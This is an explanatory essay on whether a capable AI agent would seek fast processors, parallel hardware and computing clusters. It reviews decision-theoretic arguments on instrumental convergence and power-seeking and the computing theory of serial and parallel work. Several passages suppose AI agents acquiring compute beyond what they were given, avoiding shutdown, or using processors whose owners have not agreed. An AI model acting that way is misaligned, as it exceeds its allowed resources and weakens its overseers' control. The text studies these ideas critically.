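# Why a capable AI agent would value fast processors, parallel hardware and large computing clusters

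## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. It belongs to the theory of artificial agents, a field between philosophy and computer science where researchers try to predict how a highly capable AI system would behave before anyone has built one. Computing power is among the means they name most often. An AI system reasons on physical machines, and more or better machines let it finish sooner, think for longer, or work on more problems at once. A few theorists specify that such a system would want fast processors, many processors working in parallel, links between them, and central computing clusters.

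### The list of hardware

The most specific version of the claim appears in *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry in Arbital, a reference wiki on mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend). The entry lists many strategies that an advanced AI would plausibly adopt for almost any goal, from gathering raw materials to avoiding shutdown. Its part on cognition says that an agent would aim to think both efficiently and fast. Thinking efficiently means reaching the conclusions it needs with the least negentropy (roughly, energy still in a usable form) and the least loss of other opportunities. Thinking fast means reaching them in the least time. Speed matters, according to Arbital, because many strategies achieve more the earlier they start. An agent that finds a better design sooner can build more copies of it, and an agent whose goals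 extend across the universe permanently loses galaxies as cosmic expansion carries them out of reach.

Arbital lists four hardware strategies under thinking fast. The agent would build fast serial hardware, distribute the computing problems that can be split, and build parallel hardware in large quantities, with a communications fabric between the machines. To the extent that centralised computing is more efficient, it would also build central clusters and send their answers wherever it needs them. Under thinking efficiently, Arbital lists only software strategies. The agent would improve its software and its ability to improve that software, as long as each further level of optimising the optimiser is worth the effort.

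A better algorithm saves both time and energy because it removes steps. Extra processors shorten the wait but don't by themselves reduce energy use, and running a given processor faster generally increases it. An agent with a fixed store of energy and no deadline would therefore have reason to prefer slow, energy-efficient machines, while an agent in a race might accept less efficient ones. How much an agent would want speed depends on how much an early answer helps it achieve its goal, which the list doesn't specify.

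Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence, building on the "basic drives" that Stephen Omohundro had proposed four years earlier. He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a maker of paperclips and a maker of diamonds want different end states, but both have to move energy about, and the best way to do that hardly depends on which of them is doing it. Neither has to value energy for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, the parent entry of the list, offers a rough test. It considers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable goal, and calls a strategy convergent if the best plan for at least 90% of those goals seems to fall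 within it. The threshold is arbitrary, as the entry says, and nobody has counted the programs, so the test makes the intuition more exact but still relies on it.

The hardware claim describes a default, so exceptions do not refute it. For example, an agent with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects would take only the resources it needed. The claim also requires the agent either to understand that it is a program whose results improve with more computing, or to have a history in which extra computing brought success and training reinforced whatever led to it. Arbital assumes that the agent never settles for a strategy when it can see a better one, but warns that this assumption is far more likely to fail early in a system's growth, a stage that includes every AI system in existence today.

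A further difficulty is how specific the list is. "Acquire resources" is so broad that it is hard to imagine a better plan wholly outside it. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", Arbital's own example, is narrow enough that some other plan is probably better. Building fast serial hardware falls somewhere in between, and it has to be better than renting the hardware, improving the software, or waiting for someone else to build a faster chip. Arbital gives no processor speeds, prices, energy figures or cluster sizes for making those comparisons.

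Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, drew up a similar list and attached numbers to it. Hardware is the lowest of six levels on which he thinks an AI could improve itself, and he names four ways to improve it: faster serial computation, more machines in parallel, specialised accelerator chips, and a new kind of electronic component, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He puts the early gain from serial speed at two to five times at most, because he thinks processors already run close to the limits of design and economics. More machines might bring a gain of 100 to 1,000 times or more, depending on the system's initial size, though the difficulty of connecting them and splitting the work would limit it. Specialised chips might bring 100 to 1,000 times, after at least a month for manufacture. Turchin derives none of these figures,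 and they date from 2018, so they are best read as one theorist's ranking. The ranking is still informative because he expects far more from additional machines and specialised chips than from serial speed, which comes first on Arbital's list.

### The terms, in a kitchen

A restaurant kitchen can illustrate the technical terms. A dish needs sixty peeled potatoes and one sauce. Each potato takes a cook one minute to peel, and several cooks can peel different potatoes at the same time. The sauce takes ten one-minute steps, and each step needs the result of the one before it. For example, the butter has to melt before the flour goes in, and the flour has to cook before the milk goes in.

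Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a task that must happen one after another. In the kitchen example it is ten, although the whole job contains seventy steps. Serial speed is how many of these dependent steps a machine completes per second, like how quickly one cook makes the sauce. Parallel capacity is how many operations a machine or group of machines can perform at once, so a kitchen with seven cooks has a capacity of seven.

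One cook needs seventy minutes. Seven cooks, with six peeling and one making the sauce, need ten. Sixty-one cooks also need ten, because the sauce still takes ten steps. Getting below ten minutes requires a faster sauce cook or a shorter recipe. If the sauce cook works twice as fast and twelve people peel, dinner takes five minutes. *New report*, the announcement of a paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the economics of an "intelligence explosion", calls what the faster cook provides "serial causal depth" and compares the returns on it with the returns from parallelism.

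The same kitchen shows the difference between speed and efficiency. Seven cooks working for ten minutes cost the owner seventy minutes of wages, the same as one cook working alone, so the extra speed is free in this case. Sixty-one cooks working for ten minutes cost 610 minutes of wages, 540 of which are for idle time. Real cooks also get in each other's way. If six peelers take twelve minutes to peel their potatoes when simple division gives ten, the kitchen has a parallel penalty, which is the shortfall when adding workers or copies raises output less than proportionally.

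Now suppose the restaurant opens a second kitchen across the street. The communication fabric of a computer system is the set of links and switches that carry data between processors, like the doors, the trolleys and the people who push them in the restaurant. Latency is the delay before a message sent from one place arrives at another. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link or a memory can deliver per second. A trolley that carries 300 potatoes but takes five minutes to cross the street has high bandwidth and high latency, while a runner who brings a single spoonful in twenty seconds has low bandwidth and low latency. The trolley is fine for the potatoes because the peelers lose ten minutes to the round trip, however many potatoes it carries. It is too slow for the sauce. If the two kitchens took alternate steps, the pan would cross the street nine times, adding forty-five minutes to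 ten minutes of cooking.

A centralised cluster is many processors in one place, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one task. The same number of processors scattered across a city would not qualify, even if they could do just as much work on independent tasks. Whether a cluster is worth its cost depends on how often its processors must exchange data, which is why the condition in Arbital's item on clusters matters.

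A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose chip with a fairly small number of fast cores, which make it good at long chains of dependent steps. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A wafer-scale chip is a single processor that fills most of a silicon wafer, so data can pass between its parts without leaving the silicon. Manufacturers usually cut a wafer into many separate chips.

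### Helping, seeking and getting

The claim raises three separate questions: whether such hardware would help an agent, whether the agent would seek it, and whether it could get it. Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from helping to seeking in a single sentence, using the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits that sentence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise choose not to pursue something that would serve one of them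 very well.

Even a single-minded agent has to weigh what it gives up to get a resource. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Arbital makes a similar point with the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but could also get there by paying someone else $400. The case for fast processors therefore has to show that they are a better use of money, energy and time than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing.

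Some defenders of the thesis answer that a superintelligence would accept these costs because they would be much lower for it. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who claims to know nothing of the agent's desires cannot also claim to know that its costs are low. The objection has less force for hardware than for power in general, because energy, money or time spent on chips is unavailable for any goal that needs it, and engineers can measure the amounts. Bostrom expects unlimited acquisition mainly where mature technology has made resources very easy to gather. He grants that agents without such technology may often find the investment not worth making.

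An agent in a hurry may have reason not to acquire faster hardware. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own cognition would only delay the delivery. Suppose a task takes time *T* on an agent's present machine, a new machine is *s* times as fast, and getting it occupies the agent for a time *a*. The new machine saves time only if *a* + *T*/*s* is less than *T*, that is, if *a* is less than *T*(1 − 1/*s*). If the new machine is twice as fast and takes a month to get, the task must be more than two months long. If the agent can keep working while it waits, the threshold drops to one month, however fast the new machine is. Renting an existing machine cuts *a* to minutes, so it can save time on far shorter tasks.

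Another obstacle to prediction is that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney (2025) shows this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, though he also defends "an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. The choice between one very fast processor and a thousand slower ones seems to be such a case, because which gives the agent more power depends on whether its tasks can be split up and run in parallel or must be done in sequence.

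Several kinds of evidence bear on whether fast hardware would help an agent. The theory of computation identifies tasks with long chains of steps that must be done in order, physics sets limits on speed and distance, and measurements and prices of chips show what a given speed costs now. Experiments that give language models more time or more copies show how much the speed helps, as do models of how research output changes when researchers work faster or there are more of them. This evidence could show that fast hardware helps even if no AI system ever tried to obtain it, so whether AI systems seek it needs separate evidence.

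Decision theory can establish what a rational agent with given goals would seek, but finding out what existing systems seek requires observation. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave language-model agents routine office and engineering tasks, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut. One task was to get a training job onto GPUs before a deadline. The models seldom took such shortcuts, and did so less often when the researchers made a permitted shortcut useless for the task. That pattern fits instrumental reasoning, but the researchers recorded actions, not motives, and they caution that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the convergence thesis.

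Whether an agent can get more computing power depends on money, chip supply, electricity, passwords and the vigilance of the machines' owners. Turchin notes that an AI that wanted new chips would need funds and human collaborators, and that a large order might reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates what systems can do from what they tend to do, and rates current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of human control. Obtaining some extra computing power takes far less capability, since an agent with a budget and a cloud account can rent it. The three questions are also hard to separate in practice, because an agent that never asks for more processors may have no use for them, may have been trained in a way that discourages asking, or may lack the credentials to ask. A log of its actions will rarely show which explanation is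 correct.

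## Decision theory: why computing power serves most goals

The argument that computing power serves most goals starts from expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. In this theory, an agent gives each possible future a utility, a number for how much it wants that future. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each future by the probability that the action leads there and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that most goals need physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. He concludes that such an agent will form subgoals of acquiring resources and using them well, almost whatever its final goal is. He calls these subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that the agent acts on unless something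 explicitly contradicts them.

Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility depends only on winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to search for moves and would benefit from chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to want more processors and more money, even though its utility function includes neither. Omohundro sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement. Hardware helps even with self-protection, because an agent that runs copies of itself in different places loses less when one fails.

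This argument assumes that the agent comes close to maximising expected utility. Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) defended that assumption with a theorem from economics: an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing. He expects systems that improve themselves to remove such losses. Tarsney builds his own proofs on the same assumption, but he is sceptical that pressure to avoid these losses must produce expected utility maximisers. An agent can value computing power without being fully rational, though. A robot that compares a few plans and usually picks the one that wins more games will also pick more processors, if it notices the option and gives up little to get them.

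### Dividing a hardware budget

An agent that wants more resources must still decide which hardware to buy. Omohundro derived the resource balance principle for this decision. He begins with two programs that share a fixed amount of space. Each runs faster with more space, because it can store answers it would otherwise recompute, but each added unit helps less than the one before. The total running time is shortest when one more unit would shorten both programs' running times by the same amount. If it would help one program more, moving a unit to that program from the other would shorten the total. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures match.

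An agent divides any resource best among its parts when the last unit given to each part adds the same expected utility. Omohundro applies this principle to the type, number and power of processors, the amount of memory at each level, network layout and bandwidth, power distribution, and cooling. For example, if processors sit idle waiting for data, the agent should spend its next dollar on memory or the network.

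Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to divide between serial speed (*S*), parallel capacity (*P*) and the communication fabric (*F*), and the value of its results is *V* = *S*^0.5 × *P*^0.3 × *F*^0.2. One more unit of money then adds about 0.5*V*/*S* if spent on speed, 0.3*V*/*P* if spent on capacity and 0.2*V*/*F* if spent on fabric. The best split makes these gains equal. This happens when *S*, *P* and *F* are in the ratio 5:3:2, so the agent does best by spending 50 per cent on speed, 30 per cent on capacity and 20 per cent on fabric.

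| Spending on speed, capacity, fabric | Value | Gain from one more unit of speed | Gain from one more unit of capacity | Gain from one more unit of fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 35.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 33.3 each | 33.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 28.3 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

An agent that spends 80 units on speed has spent too much on it, and its next unit would add almost five times as much value if spent on capacity instead. Smaller mistakes matter little. An equal split between the two, for example, loses only 7 per cent of the best possible value.

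The best split changes when a task is wholly serial, like the sauce in the kitchen example. Capacity and fabric contribute nothing, so their terms drop out and the value becomes *S*^0.5. An agent that kept the old split would get 7.1, while one that spent all 100 units on speed would get 10. The gains from spending one more unit on each resource are no longer equal at the optimum, because extra capacity adds nothing however little the agent has. They are equal only across the resources that the agent buys. If the agent has a thousand unrelated serial tasks, capacity becomes valuable again because the agent can run them side by side.

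The exponents in this example are invented, and they determine the result. Omohundro's version of the design problem takes the task, the probability of each instance, and the available technology as given. An agent that doesn't know what tasks it will face has to guess the exponents and hedge. The calculation also assumes that the agent can buy hardware in small increments. Processors and switches are sold as whole units, so the agent would have to compare complete designs.

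How much to spend in total is a separate question. The exponents above add up to one, so doubling the budget doubles the value, however large the budget already is. If each exponent were half as large, the best split would stay the same, but doubling the budget would raise the value by only 41 per cent. Returns could diminish even faster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a view he opposes, that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If so, going from 1,000 processors to 10,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100, though it takes a hundred times as many new machines. An agent facing such returns would soon do better to spend its money on something else. It would also stop deliberating once acting had a higher expected utility than thinking further about how to act, which Omohundro notes eventually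 happens.

### What an earlier answer is worth

An agent should devote part of its budget to speed only if it gains something by getting answers sooner. Omohundro gives several reasons why it usually would. An agent that acquires a resource earlier can use it for longer and can keep others from taking it first. The agent has to discover and install an efficiency improvement only once but benefits from it for as long as it operates, so each day of delay loses a day of those benefits.

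The value of a faster computer can depend on when its results can be used. Suppose a better production plan would save a factory $1,000 a day and takes 20 days to compute. If the factory can adopt the plan as soon as it is ready, a machine twice as fast starts the savings ten days earlier, which is worth up to $10,000. If the factory can change its production line only during a shutdown 30 days from now, both machines finish in time and the extra speed is worth nothing. If the shutdown is 15 days away and the next one comes a year later, only the faster machine finishes in time, and the extra speed is worth a year of savings, or $365,000.

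Competition can also make speed valuable. When the first to finish wins the whole contract, a lead of an hour may be worth as much as a lead of a year. But if both competitors double their speed, neither gains an advantage, even though both have paid for the hardware.

Early results are also worth more when an agent can reinvest what it gains. If its resources grow by 1 per cent a day, starting ten days earlier leaves it with about 10 per cent more at every later date while the growth continues. Once growth reaches a limit, the head start no longer leaves it with more. Speed is also of little use when the next step depends on something outside the machine, such as a crop ripening. An early answer can do harm if the agent commits to it just before relevant, easily obtained evidence arrives.

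Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent that can repeatedly reinvest its gains picks the investment with the highest return per unit of time. He compares an investment that multiplies resources by 100 in one year with one that multiplies them by 1.001 in one hour. Repeated every hour for a year, the second multiplies them by more than 6,000. He therefore predicts that an AI would start by improving its own code, and would rent or otherwise obtain existing processors before building chip factories, which impose a long delay. Better code and extra processors also reinforce each other, because more hardware raises the return on better algorithms.

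The strength of this argument depends on how long the quick gains last. Yudkowsky expects improvements in code to hit a ceiling eventually. If the hourly gains ran out after two months, they would multiply the agent's resources only about four times, and the slower investment would return more over the year. An agent that foresaw this might order the factory on the first day, if it could spare the money. Still, the argument suggests that an agent's first additional hardware would be whatever is already available to rent, even if a custom design would suit its tasks better. Yudkowsky also expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, noting that humans dominate the planet without having evolved the fastest neurons.

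### What the proofs establish

I. J. Good published a theorem in 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose an agent must choose between two designs, one worth 10 and the other worthless, and has no idea which is which. Guessing has an expected value of 5. A free test that identifies the good design raises this to 10, and a test that reveals nothing leaves it at 5. Tarsney relates his own results to Good's theorem and extends the point to improvements in cognition that let an agent extract more information from evidence it already has, as extra computing often does. But computing takes time and energy. If running the test reduced the agent's payoff by 6, its expected value would be at most 4, so the agent would do better to guess.

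Gallow describes a strange case in which an agent that wants only paperclips would give some up to avoid free information. A predictor who is never wrong has studied the agent's program, and has already awarded it 100 paperclips if he foresaw that it would later hand one over. If the agent learns the prediction, it will see no point in handing one over, so it can expect to have received nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one over, because on one theory of rational choice doing so is good evidence that it received the 100. It would therefore give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and finish with 9. The case requires a predictor who rewards the agent for what its program would do, and an agent that cannot bind itself to a plan in advance. It shows that Good's theorem has limits, but it gives an agent with an ordinary engineering problem little reason to compute less.

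*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to the regions, and those resources determine what it can do in each. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones, and its utility depends on the final state of the regions. The paper calls a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns the resources it uses and also yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into them. The paper shows that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about without making its plan any worse, as long as the lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves idle. The new resources have positive value if the best plan includes an action that requires them.

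A data centre that earned back its costs would be a cheap lunch in this sense. In the model, however, an agent has no reason to want fast computing in particular. Only the final state counts, so finishing early has no value in itself. The agent also takes the best feasible strategy without having to work out which one that is, so it does not need processors for planning. The model therefore supports acquiring computers as tools for acting on the world, but it leaves out the main reason for wanting them, which is thinking. Tarsney adds that a result tied to one kind of environment gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

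His own model allows any finite tree of choices and chance events. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome over another and excluding only agents that are indifferent to everything. An agent that can move to a position offering all its old lotteries and some new ones is more likely than not to move there. If the new position widens the set in every direction, the agent moves there with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

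For example, suppose an agent can reach any outcome it aims at with a probability of 60 per cent, and its failures are spread evenly over the other outcomes. If extra processors raise that probability to 70 per cent, they widen the agent's set of lotteries in every direction, and almost every agent would take them. Tarsney mentions money, energy and computing power as resources that might have this effect. He cautions that the connection is somewhat tenuous, because assuming that such resources help with *any* end takes a good deal of idealisation. An agent that pays for processors also gives up whatever else the money could have done, and he grants that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that one of these relations can rank. He argues that an idealised result can still describe real choices approximately, as Good's theorem does even though information is almost never free.

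Tarsney's proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions for agents with unknown goals is simple. Take ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are equally likely. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to 25 per cent, which leaves the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers A, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11. Hardware choices can have the same structure, since a thousand slower processors might let an agent check a plan against a thousand separate dangers, while one very fast processor might give it a better chance of finishing a single long proof.

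Tarsney thinks his results predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He says they may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful parties. Renting a cluster gives an agent far less than absolute power, so we will learn more about its hardware from the prices and tasks it faces than from these theorems.

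### Agents with random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own cognition. In a one-off decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. His result differs from Tarsney's largely because the two describe outcomes differently. Gallow's possible worlds include the agent's own choices, so buying processors and not buying them can never lead to the same world. He also assumes that how much the agent wants one world is independent of how much it wants any other. An agent that wants a world with a thousand paperclips made with new processors is therefore no more likely to want a world with a thousand paperclips made without them. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and different choices can lead to the same outcome.

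Defenders of the hardware claim can object that Gallow's independence assumption removes what makes a means useful. A processor helps a paperclip maker because a paperclip counts the same whichever machine planned it. Most goals that people give to machines are like this. Someone who asks for a correct proof, for example, usually cares little about how many processors worked on it. Gallow could correctly answer that this is already knowledge about the agent's desires. The case for computing power is more convincing when it is based on what we know about the goals of designed systems than when it assumes we know nothing about them. Tarsney offers a more limited reply. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still choose power more often than not, though no longer with certainty.

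One of the biases Gallow finds in random desires, towards acts that allow more choices later, could support the hardware claim. Imagine that an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and that taking a prize ends the game. If its desires for the prizes are independent and come from the same distribution, it has only a one in ten chance of liking the first prize best, so it will usually wait. Buying a general-purpose computer might be attractive for the same reason, because it allows many later projects. But a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards keeping or gaining resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, random desires make it more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

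Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He suggests that this may count against cognitive enhancement, since the agent won't know what it will choose afterwards. This objection seems weaker for faster hardware than for new software. A program would mostly reach the same conclusions sooner on a faster processor, but rewriting it might change those conclusions.

### From useful to pursued

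Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish what would help an agent from what it would pursue. This distinction affects modest and extreme versions of the hardware claim differently. Most of Thorstad's paper concerns a third, much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He grants that most people sometimes pursue money, and says he hopes to be paid monthly for his work. Renting a server for a job that needs it is like earning a salary, and an agent that cares about honesty and its user's budget can still do it. Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob applies when the processors belong to someone who hasn't agreed to share them.

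Thorstad's criticism of counting arguments is harder to answer. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of models, positions with more options give an agent at least as much power under most ways of reassigning its rewards among the possible states. Thorstad replies that such a count is weak evidence of how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her, and being able to swap those two values on paper doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. He also shows that the count can depend on how the modeller represents the options. If the modeller replaces a single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem favours going there and staying.

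Someone defending the hardware claim could argue from how developers train AI systems instead of counting possible goals. Training that rewards solved problems will tend to favour systems that obtain more computing power, if computing power helps and the system has some way of getting it. This is a more credible reason to expect agents to seek computing power, rather than just benefit from it, but it makes the prediction depend on the training. Developers could also penalise waste, or reward an agent for staying within the machines they gave it. An agent that had learned either lesson might know that more processors would help and still not seek them.

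### An agent that knows what it runs on

An agent can plan to get more hardware only if it understands how hardware affects its own results. This condition appears explicitly in the 2016 text of a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. A chess program that plays better on a faster computer lacks this understanding, and it can choose only chess moves, so it can't plan to rent a server. To plan for better hardware, an agent has to believe that it runs on a machine, that a better machine would improve its results, and that it can do something to get one. The self-improving systems that Omohundro described would meet this condition by design, because they would contain models of their own program and hardware and learn from watching themselves run. He said in 2007 that no such system existed yet.

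According to the entry in 2016, the necessary abilities seemed well above the range of AI programs at the time. That is now out of date, since language-model agents handle tasks such as getting a training job onto GPUs, as in the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. But such tasks require only general knowledge about computers. An agent that wants GPUs for itself also has to apply that knowledge to its own case, and its tools may run on different machines from the model that does its reasoning. For example, if a coding agent rents a larger server, its user's tests may run faster, but the language model that chooses its next step still runs on the AI company's chips, at the same speed as before.

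According to LessWrong, an agent could also come to seek computing power through reinforcement alone, without understanding why it helps. To learn this, the agent would need its own actions to affect how much hardware it received. If engineers added processors on a fixed schedule, the agent would have no successful request to repeat. A habit learned this way might also be narrower than a reasoned strategy. It could continue after extra processors had stopped helping, and it might not extend to a kind of chip the agent had never used.

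## Theory of computation: which problems can be split and which cannot

An agent that divides a budget between serial speed and parallel capacity needs to know how much of its work can happen at the same time. Computer scientists describe this with two numbers, work and depth. Work is the total number of steps in a task, and depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The dinner in the kitchen example has a work of 70 and a depth of 10.

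These two numbers set a minimum running time. *N* processors can perform at most *N* steps at once, so the running time is at least the work divided by *N*. They can't shorten the chain either, so the running time is also at least the depth. Four cooks need at least 17.5 minutes to make the dinner, because 70 divided by 4 is 17.5. A hundred cooks need at least ten minutes, because the chain takes that long.

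*Work & Span*, a set of lecture slides from Utrecht University, also gives a maximum running time, which is the depth plus the work divided by *N*. It holds as long as no processor stands idle while a step is ready to start. Four cooks can all be busy for at most 17.5 minutes before the work runs out. A cook is idle only when the others have started every available step, so each minute with an idle cook shortens the longest remaining chain by one minute, and there can be at most ten such minutes. The dinner therefore takes at most 27.5 minutes. The maximum is never more than twice the minimum, so if communication is free, an agent that knows only the work and the depth can predict the running time to within a factor of two. The work divided by the depth is also roughly the number of processors the agent can use, which is seven for the dinner.

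Depth depends on the method as well as the task. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 dependent additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of additions but only ten rounds. An agent with plenty of slow processors would look for such methods before paying for faster ones. Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that an AI designed by humans will start out with far more serial steps than it needs, and that better algorithms could remove many of them.

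The human brain suggests that some very useful thinking is shallow. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience, which holds that anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Billions of neurons may be active at each step. Recognising a face therefore involves an enormous amount of work but very little depth.

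### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up when only part of a job can run in parallel. Let *p* be the share of the job, measured by the time it takes on one processor, that *N* processors can divide evenly among themselves. The rest must run on one processor. The speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and 95 of those minutes are work that can run in parallel, so *p* is 0.95. The other five minutes remain however many processors the agent buys, so the speed-up is always less than 20-fold.

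| Machine | Time in minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 processors | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| 2,000 processors | 5.05 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 processors, one of them twice as fast | 2.59 | 38.5 |
| 1,000 processors, all of them twice as fast | 2.55 | 39.3 |

Adding a second thousand processors increases the speed-up by about 1 per cent, while doubling the speed of every processor doubles it. Almost all of the gain from faster processors comes from the one that runs the serial part. An agent with a job like this would do best with one very fast processor for the serial part and many cheaper ones for the rest.

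The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the argument without equations in a short paper (Amdahl, 1967). He was answering people who claimed that single computers had reached their limit and that progress would have to come from connecting many of them. He observed that managing data accounted for about 40 per cent of executed instructions, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Since this overhead seemed to be sequential, he concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones. His percentages describe the computers of the 1960s, but the formula works for any percentage. If only 0.1 per cent of a job is serial, the maximum speedup is 1,000 times.

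The formula leaves out the overhead of coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes wait while the other used the memory. With many processors, coordination can take so much time that adding more slows the job down. Suppose a job contains 10,000 seconds of perfectly divisible work, but each processor adds one second of coordination to the total time. A hundred processors would finish in 200 seconds, while a thousand would take 1,010.

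Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that scientists with more processors rarely run the same problem and instead take on larger ones. He argued that they make a simulation finer until it takes as long as they are willing to wait, which mostly increases the parallel part. The time for loading the program and other serial tasks stays about the same. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three physics programs that spent between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of their time on serial parts. For a fixed problem, Amdahl's formula would limit their speed-up on 1,024 processors to between about 110 and 200. With larger problems, Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

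His formula for the scaled speed-up is *N* − (*N* − 1)*s*, where *s* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. If a thousand processors run for an hour and 5 per cent of that hour is serial, they do about 950 times as much work as one processor would in an hour.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two laws appear to disagree because they measure the serial share on different machines. Its example is a job on ten processors that spends 60 per cent of its running time on serial work. Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 4.6, while putting the same 60 per cent into Amdahl's gives only 1.6, but Amdahl's formula requires the serial share on one processor. If the parallel run takes one hour, a single processor would need 0.6 hours for the serial part and 4 hours for the rest, so the serial share is 0.6 out of 4.6, or 13 per cent. With that share,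 Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

Which law matters to an agent depends on what it does with extra capacity. An agent waiting for the answer to one fixed question faces Amdahl's limit. An agent that would benefit from a finer forecast can use many more processors, though 950 times as much computing doesn't necessarily make the forecast 950 times as useful. Larger problems may also require more steps in sequence. A simulation on a finer grid usually has to advance in smaller time steps, and the enlarged Sandia problems took the full machine about 32 times as long to simulate the same length of physical time.

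### Why one fast processor can replace several slow ones

A processor that performs ten billion steps a second can do the work of ten processors that each perform a billion. It performs one step of the first processor's work, then one of the second's, and so on, completing a round of ten in the time a slow processor needs for a single step. The ten slow processors can't match its speed when each step depends on the one before, because only one of them can work at a time.

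The bounds on running time lead to the same result. The fast processor does all the work in a tenth of the time one slow processor would take. Ten slow processors need at least that long, and at least as long as one of them would take to complete the chain. A cook who works ten times as fast as normal makes the kitchen's dinner in seven minutes, while ten ordinary cooks need ten. If the total number of steps per second is the same and memory is no obstacle, the single fast processor is at least as fast on every task.

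Memory is often an obstacle, however. To imitate ten processors, the fast one has to store the data of all ten and fetch it ten times as quickly. Large memories are generally slower than small ones, so designers give each processor a small, fast memory for the data it is using. A program's data may fit into ten of these memories but not into one, so a single processor may constantly have to fetch data from a slower memory. For this reason, some programs on the Alliant FX/8, an eight-processor computer of the 1980s, ran more than eight times as fast on eight processors as on one.

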